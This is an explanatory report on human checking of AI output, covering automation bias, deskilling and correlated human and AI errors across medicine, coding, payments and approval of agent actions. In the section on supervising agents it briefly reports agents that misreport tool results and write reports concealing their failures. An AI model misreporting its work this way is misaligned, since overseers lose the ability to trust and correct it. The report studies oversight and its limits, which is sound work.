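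An employer will find these distinctions hard to apply after an error, because an approval looks the same in the records whether the clerk ignored the invoice, misjudged it or had no time to open it. Asking the clerk may not settle which of these happened. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

### Doctors and a failing AI

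In the student experiments, the aid was wrong at a constant rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an accurate system becomes unreliable. The researchers asked 48 physicians in Germany, including 18 final-year medical students, to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they controlled its answers and made it right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

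Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this requirement cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people notice and override the AI's mistakes.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time and would have done better by copying the AI. As the AI got worse, they became more accurate than it was, which means they rejected some of its wrong answers. But they were less accurate than participants who judged without it. In the last block, where every answer from the AI was wrong, they were right 58% of the time.

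Judging first, which many people recommend, did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. That 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

In the group that judged first, participants' unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so they had not become tired or worse at listening. Their accuracy dropped after they saw the AI's answers, which means they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. This is strong bias, since each of them had listened to the recording and reached a view before deferring. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell, although those answers were no less accurate than before, and it fell sooner than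 their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

A small decline in an AI's accuracy is hard to notice without feedback, because the only clue is how often the user disagrees with it. Suppose someone classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on about three recordings in ten, and with one that is right half the time on about five. They could easily attribute the two extra disagreements to their own mistakes. In the last block, though, the same person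 would disagree with the AI on seven or eight recordings in ten, and most participants still didn't report a problem.

The researchers added another clue to that block by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the mismatch on the final drop from the effect of the wrong advice. A doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient than these participants did, which should make errors easier to catch. But a clinical system would probably fail less abruptly, and the doctor would have less time.

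### When people trust machines too little

The participants who scored 81% with a 90% reliable AI had the opposite problem of overruling it too often. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues documented algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a related pattern among physicians, who often dismiss correct AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. A checker who does this may look independent but will catch few of the errors that match what they already believed.

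In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how good their own information was. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People who check an AI this way will reject some of its good advice and look least carefully at its confident errors.

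Such studies make it hard to tell whether people are responding to the machine or would treat any adviser the same way. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had already been given 5 out of 10, and asked what mark it deserved. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The study attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

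When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error when they thought a colleague had given the mark. When the original mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether they thought a colleague or an algorithm had given it.

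The experiment found that teachers deferred to harsh marks labelled as AI-generated, but it found no clear over-correction of lenient ones. The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is therefore too broad. The result for lenient marks is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.41 points further away. That range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

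The label explains only a small part of the teachers' mistakes. Leaving a harsh mark unchanged would have put a teacher 3 points off. Teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague were still 1.38 points off on average, even though they had the answer key. Much of the error seems to come simply from seeing somebody else's answer, which would apply equally to a payments clerk checking a figure typed in by a colleague.

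To explain why people would defer to a machine only when it is harsh, Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. They also rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both the harsh and the lenient scenarios, which does not fit the explanation well.

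### What decides the direction

In theory, a checker who disagrees with the system should defer to it when it is more likely to be right in that case. Checkers rarely know when that is true, so they have to rely on other signs.

Seeing a system fail can lower people's trust in it, but only if they recognise the failure. By the end of the heart-sound trial, participants had seen 20 wrong answers, but their average trust had fallen only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Explaining why a system makes mistakes can also restore trust that should stay low. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had.

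A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. This suggests that people would defer more to a screen that displays "pay this supplier" than to one that displays the old and new bank details side by side. AI's reputation can also increase deference. In a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, players first judged whether a partner was likely to cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Greek teachers deferred to the AI label much less, perhaps because they had an answer key, while the players could only guess.

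Expertise does not reliably predict who will accept wrong outputs. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. In the 1998 study, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees and on those who were confident with technology, and no clear effect on the rest, though the differences between these groups are uncertain. A bank's most enthusiastic AI users may not be the best people to check AI outputs.

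The effect of making people accountable depends on whether they feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their pilots, which had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may simply be that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more.

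Accountability can even encourage people to follow a system they distrust, if overruling it is riskier for them personally. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, an American system that advises doctors on prescriptions. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being seen as "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, losing their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable at predicting what a defendant would do, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

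## How AI makes errors harder to see and wears down the checker's skill

In the flight-simulator experiments, participants could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at a gauge. An AI system's mistakes often take much more work to find, and people who rely on the system may gradually lose the skill to find them.

### How AI errors differ from those of conventional software

Rule-based software follows fixed instructions, and many of its failures are obvious, such as a crash, an empty field or a payment dated 31 February. A clerk can hold that payment without knowing anything about the supplier. Other failures are silent, as when a program with an outdated tax rate produces amounts that look reasonable. AI therefore differs from rule-based software in degree, but the difference affects the checker in several ways.

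AI errors tend to be plausible. A language model produces text that resembles its training examples, so a wrong answer usually has the same form and fluency as a right one. The checker can no longer rely on clumsy wording or odd formatting as a warning. The checker may also have nothing to compare the output with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version, and cites research in which people took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In signal detection terms, correct and wrong items look more alike, so the checker's sensitivity falls.

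AI errors can also vary between runs. Many systems choose among likely outputs partly at random, so they may read an invoice correctly one day and misread it the next. This makes catching any one error less useful. Suppose a faulty rule misreads all 100 invoices from one supplier, and a checker has a 30% chance of noticing each error. On average, the checker misses two or three before catching one. A programmer can then correct the rule and search for the payments already made. If an AI system makes 100 unrelated errors, catching one doesn't help find the others, and the checker misses about 70. Real AI errors often cluster, for instance around an unusual invoice layout, so the number missed will usually fall between these two figures.

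Finally, an AI system's errors can change even when nobody has touched the software. Because the system learned from past data, it may become less accurate when suppliers redesign their invoices or a new type of purchase becomes common. Engineers call this data drift. Drift makes the checker's experience less useful. A clerk who has learned that the system often misreads handwritten invoices may keep focusing on those after the errors start appearing elsewhere. Rules go out of date too, but a programmer can read a rule and see what it does.

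### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Programming is a good place to study silent errors, because code can run, pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI coding agent, which writes and edits code on request, for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and triggered a comment describing the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

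They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks, but average confidence barely did:

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
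| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed very little. Time was a better clue. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

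In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did something beyond running the required checks. But in 23 cases these efforts were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The billing task shows why such checks often fail. The faulty code totals ordinary and cancelled charges correctly, but after a $50 charge and a $50 refund it still shows $50 to pay instead of nothing. Only a refund exposes the defect, so a person has to suspect refunds to choose a test that would find it.

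In 35 cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect. In five of those they didn't recognise what the result meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Two defects were fixed without a targeted test.

After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted them better and understood the results more often. Some of this gain may come from practice. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence.

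Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, one task in three contained a silent defect, which is more than a good agent would produce, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

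### What a narrow instruction leaves out

An omission is harder for a checker to catch than a wrong answer because it leaves nothing on the screen to test. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether language models leave out dangerous information when they are given a narrow task. The experiment used 64 invented descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

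When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the emergency nearly every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models generally did the nodule work-up properly, so they would have scored highly on a test of only the requested task. No model reported the emergency when told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, which is less surprising because they were following the instruction.

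Newer and larger models were not reliably better. In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its answers to the ordinary request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and still did in 96% when Shin told it not to include any other finding or safety warning.

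A conventional nodule detector would also fail to report a collapsed lung, but the hospital knows that it covers only nodules and can assign someone to look for the rest. What a general-purpose model reports depends on the wording of the request and the choice of model, so a doctor who has seen a model report an emergency unprompted may wrongly rely on it to do so again. In the payments queue, a model that extracts the supplier, account number and amount could leave out a note saying that the invoice replaces one already paid. A clerk who sees only those fields would have no reason to hold the payment.

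Giving a person the same narrow question may not help much. Shin cites an earlier experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. In another, 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. An open question worked better for the models. Shin gave a second model the original description and asked what the first model's report had left out, and it identified every missing emergency in 24 scenarios. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios without an emergency.

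Shin worked alone, built the descriptions from templates, and had two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the answers. Shin rescored only Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge, and Haiku's main results did not change. The percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would see. The more dependable result is that the same model, given the same description, could report an emergency or leave it out depending on the request.

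### Supervising agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, choosing tools and acting on files, accounts or websites, so the checker has more to examine than one finished output. In accounts payable, an agent might read an invoice, look up the supplier, update its bank details, answer a query by email and schedule the payment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot realistically do everything such systems require of them.

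Errors are harder to see partly because an AI agent can produce records of its work faster than anyone can read them. A full record includes the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used, the settings it gave them and its exchanges with other software. Some of this material may change or disappear before a person can read it. Checking only the final result is quicker but can miss errors in earlier steps. For example, if an agent looks up the wrong supplier in its second step, it can carry out every later step correctly and produce a payment confirmation that looks normal.

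Long sequences also give errors more chances to occur. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of 50-step tasks contain at least one error. The agent may correct some of these errors and build on others. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, use real tools with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. Agents have also produced reports that concealed their failures. A checker who reads the agent's summary instead of the underlying records may therefore be misled.

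Many agents ask a person for permission before certain actions, but people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. It resembles alarm fatigue, but an alarm goes off because something looked suspicious, whereas an agent may request approval for every action of a certain type, however routine. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day. Reading each for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes, and clicking through them at five seconds each takes 17. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who clicks through saves nearly seven hours in a five-day week but also receives about one harmful request, and may never find out that it was harmful.

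The person giving permission often wants the job finished, which gives them a reason to say yes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could make future systems harder to check, because developers who treat approvals as evidence of good work may unintentionally train agents to write confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without thinking. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

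Their paper argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how many harmful actions people approve. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did with search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. That difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. The coding study partly supports them, since participants who regularly delegated work to AI agents were no better at finding silent defects.

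### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence from pilots

If knowledge of the work helps people find hidden errors, it matters whether they keep that knowledge once a machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant's output smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. These skills deteriorate without use, and automation takes away the everyday work that maintains them.

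Bainbridge also noted that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore gets less practice and harder problems. A clerk who enters every invoice by hand learns what each supplier usually charges. After automation, the clerk needs that knowledge only for the occasional invoice that the software gets wrong.

Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. Pilots flew with the autopilot off, then without the display that shows them where to steer, and finally with everything off. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. According to Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping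 track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating such a mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". A checker's job is almost entirely this kind of work.

Comparing pilots' skills can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, but other evidence also suggests it did. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

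### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the video as the doctor watches. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

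The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This figure can't show what share of adenomas the doctors caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. It would also fall if fewer of the later patients had adenomas. That may have happened, since Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier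 workload might explain the decline.

Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the same pattern could also appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The drop was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates often fall back on their own. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

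Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think regular AI use may have made the doctors feel less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. If so, their attention might return soon after the AI is removed, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres:

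| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but showed no sign of a lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days.

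The two studies' results may be compatible. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Polyps of 5 millimetres or more are also easier to find than the smallest adenomas, so the trial could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find the smallest ones.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI stayed steady after AI was introduced, although their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Learning with the tool may even improve skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked AI-assisted training to better performance without AI later, but studied only six doctors.

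Health workers are more worried than this evidence warrants. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### Why a better tool can leave weaker people

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models how an organisation could end up with unskilled checkers even if nobody is careless. In the model, people check work with the help of an automated tool that sometimes stops working. Their combined sensitivity depends on three sources of evidence, which add up when d′ is squared:

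d′² = basic evidence + human skill + the tool's evidence

Basic evidence is what people can detect without special training. Human skill changes over time:

skill next period = share of skill that survives × skill now + new practice and training

Practice and training cost money, so the organisation weighs them against the errors they prevent. A good tool makes that bargain worse. In one worked case, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, an extra unit of skill raises detection by about 7 percentage points alongside a weak tool and by about 0.1 points alongside a strong one. An organisation that keeps its total costs as low as possible will therefore cut training as the tool improves. The simulation gives these results after a long spell in which the tool has worked:

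| Tool | Tool's evidence | Human skill kept | Errors caught with tool | Caught when tool first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong tool is still the better choice on average. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, and the one using the weak tool misses 15.0%. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong tool misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do while the tool is down. If errors are more common during failures, perhaps because one software change both disabled the tool and introduced the mistakes, the average understates the danger.

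These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements. The result also depends on people contributing while the tool works. If they contributed only when it failed, improving the tool would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

Under the model, a promise to retrain people after a failure may also not be enough. If 10% of skill is lost each period and new training takes four periods to work, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with about 1.37 units, compared with one unit if no skill were lost. The Norwegian trial is consistent with little or no loss over several months, at least for people who already have the skill. An organisation can still lose skill when experienced staff leave and their replacements have never done the work without the tool.

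This calculation counts from the moment somebody recognises that the tool has failed. A crash is easy to recognise, but data drift can make the tool useless while its results still look normal. Nobody then starts retraining, and the checkers keep relying on a tool that no longer catches the errors.

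## What happens when AI helps or replaces the checker

An organisation whose checkers miss too many errors can give some of the checking to a second AI system. In the payments queue, this system would compare each invoice with the payment the first system prepared. It could advise the clerk, who would still decide on every payment. It could filter the queue, showing the clerk only the payments it flagged and releasing the rest. Or it could check alone, holding or releasing payments without a clerk. Errors get through at a different point in each arrangement.

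### Advice, filtering and checking alone

When AI advises the clerk, a faulty payment goes through if the clerk approves it, whatever the AI advised. The clerk may dismiss a correct warning or assume that a payment is sound because there was no warning. Wrong advice can also lead people to misjudge cases they would have got right alone, as in the heart-sound trial. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies of nurses who handled certain routine cases easily without AI. When the same cases came with misleading predictions, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The researchers think this happened because the nurses could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong, not because they made too little effort.

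AI advice can also help reviewers catch errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded to the lawsuit. With an AI assistant that pointed them to passages in the case documents, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. A reviewer can check a cited passage in seconds, which may be why this advice worked so much better than the predictions the nurses saw.

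When AI filters payments and a clerk checks only the ones it flags, an error escapes if the AI misses it or if the clerk releases a payment that was rightly flagged. The clerk can therefore never catch more errors than the AI flags. If the AI flags 90% of wrong payments and the clerk recognises 60% of those, together they catch 54%. Holding every flagged payment would catch 90%, but it would also hold up the correct payments that the AI flagged by mistake. The clerk helps mainly by releasing those. The clerk's 60% may rise a little with filtering, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common in what they check.

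A filter has to flag the right items for review, and overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' hospital records. A rule accepted some of each agent's answers automatically and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Two agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's.

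When AI checks alone, nobody else can catch the errors it misses. Some clinics' systems for detecting diabetic eye disease are designed to work this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 900-person trial of one such system, in which no specialist reviewed its readings at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of people who had the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

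### How accuracy can hold steady while people catch fewer errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, is the study mentioned earlier in which AI help barely changed people's accuracy. Sampura Research led it, with co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online participants on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

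In one condition, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. Participants saw them in random order and did not learn which one the model preferred. This is the help that left overall accuracy almost unchanged (61.7%, against 62.5% without it) while accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

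| Correct group answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With help | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The help added 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and removed 56 on questions it got wrong, a net loss of 8. The loss per question was much larger than the gain, but the totals were close because Sonnet was right almost twice as often as it was wrong.

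Overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. In another condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. With this help, groups were right 64.5% of the time, two percentage points more than without it. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Seeing the correct answer on the list did not help participants much. On questions about deception where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the correct one was also listed, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time. One question concerned a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about them. Three people working alone correctly judged the report not deceptive. Three others saw a list that included the argument that the report tried to obscure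 the reason for the trade. All three called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the people working alone.

The 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors that an independent second opinion could have exposed. It is not strictly a catch rate, because the groups without help never saw Sonnet's answers. The study also did not establish that it assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the participants. On some factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so its advice may have differed from the answer used for comparison. Still, the drop was similar with two models and two kinds of help.

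The same data are discouraging for filters that choose between the AI's answer and people's. Using the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided group had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The filters tested mostly compared how confident the model and the people were. Across 260 set-ups, even the best filter for each one scored on average 0.3 points below always using the more accurate of the two. Confident errors were part of the reason. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so a filter based on consistency kept its answer.

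### When two checks fail together

Suppose a clerk misses 40% of wrong payments, an AI checker misses 10%, and a hold by either one stops the payment. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 40% of 10%, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same payments, the figure is higher:

both miss = h × a + r × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

Here h and a are the miss rates of the human and the AI, and r is the correlation between their misses. With r at 0.3, the second part of the formula is 0.3 × 0.147, or about 4.4%, so both miss 8.4%. The AI alone would miss 10%, which means the clerk now adds very little:

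| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Extra errors the clerk catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| 0.41 | 10.0% | 0 |

The highest correlation these two miss rates allow is 0.41, at which the clerk misses everything the AI misses. A 40% miss rate for the clerk is not especially pessimistic. In a study by Dong and colleagues, teachers reviewing AI scores missed 56% of the seeded errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

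In practice, human and AI errors overlap. In the 416-person study, groups without help were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

Some cancers are hard for both radiologists and AI to detect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. The AI gave its highest suspicion score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman has been cleared. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Even in hindsight, radiologists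 found no visible sign of cancer in 68.9% of the images.

Two checkers can also share bad data. If the clerk and the AI both compare bank details with the same outdated supplier list, both will approve a payment to a closed account. Similarly, an AI checker built on the same model as the payments software may misread an invoice in the same way. Buying the checker from another company may help less than one would hope. In the 416-person study, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while human and model errors correlated at only 0.41. The unaided groups were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets.

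People can adopt the AI's errors when they see its verdict. When groups saw Sonnet's suggestions, the share of questions that both the group and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. Asking people to do their own research may not solve this. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

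Hiding the AI's verdict from the people keeps the two verdicts separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but it saved no initial reading time because both radiologists still read every mammogram.

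### The case for less human checking

If a clerk catches an extra 1.6 of every 100 errors, holds sound payments by mistake and costs a salary, the company may be better off without the clerk. Much research supports this view. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

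Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right about 55% of the time, the AI about 73% and the two together about 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

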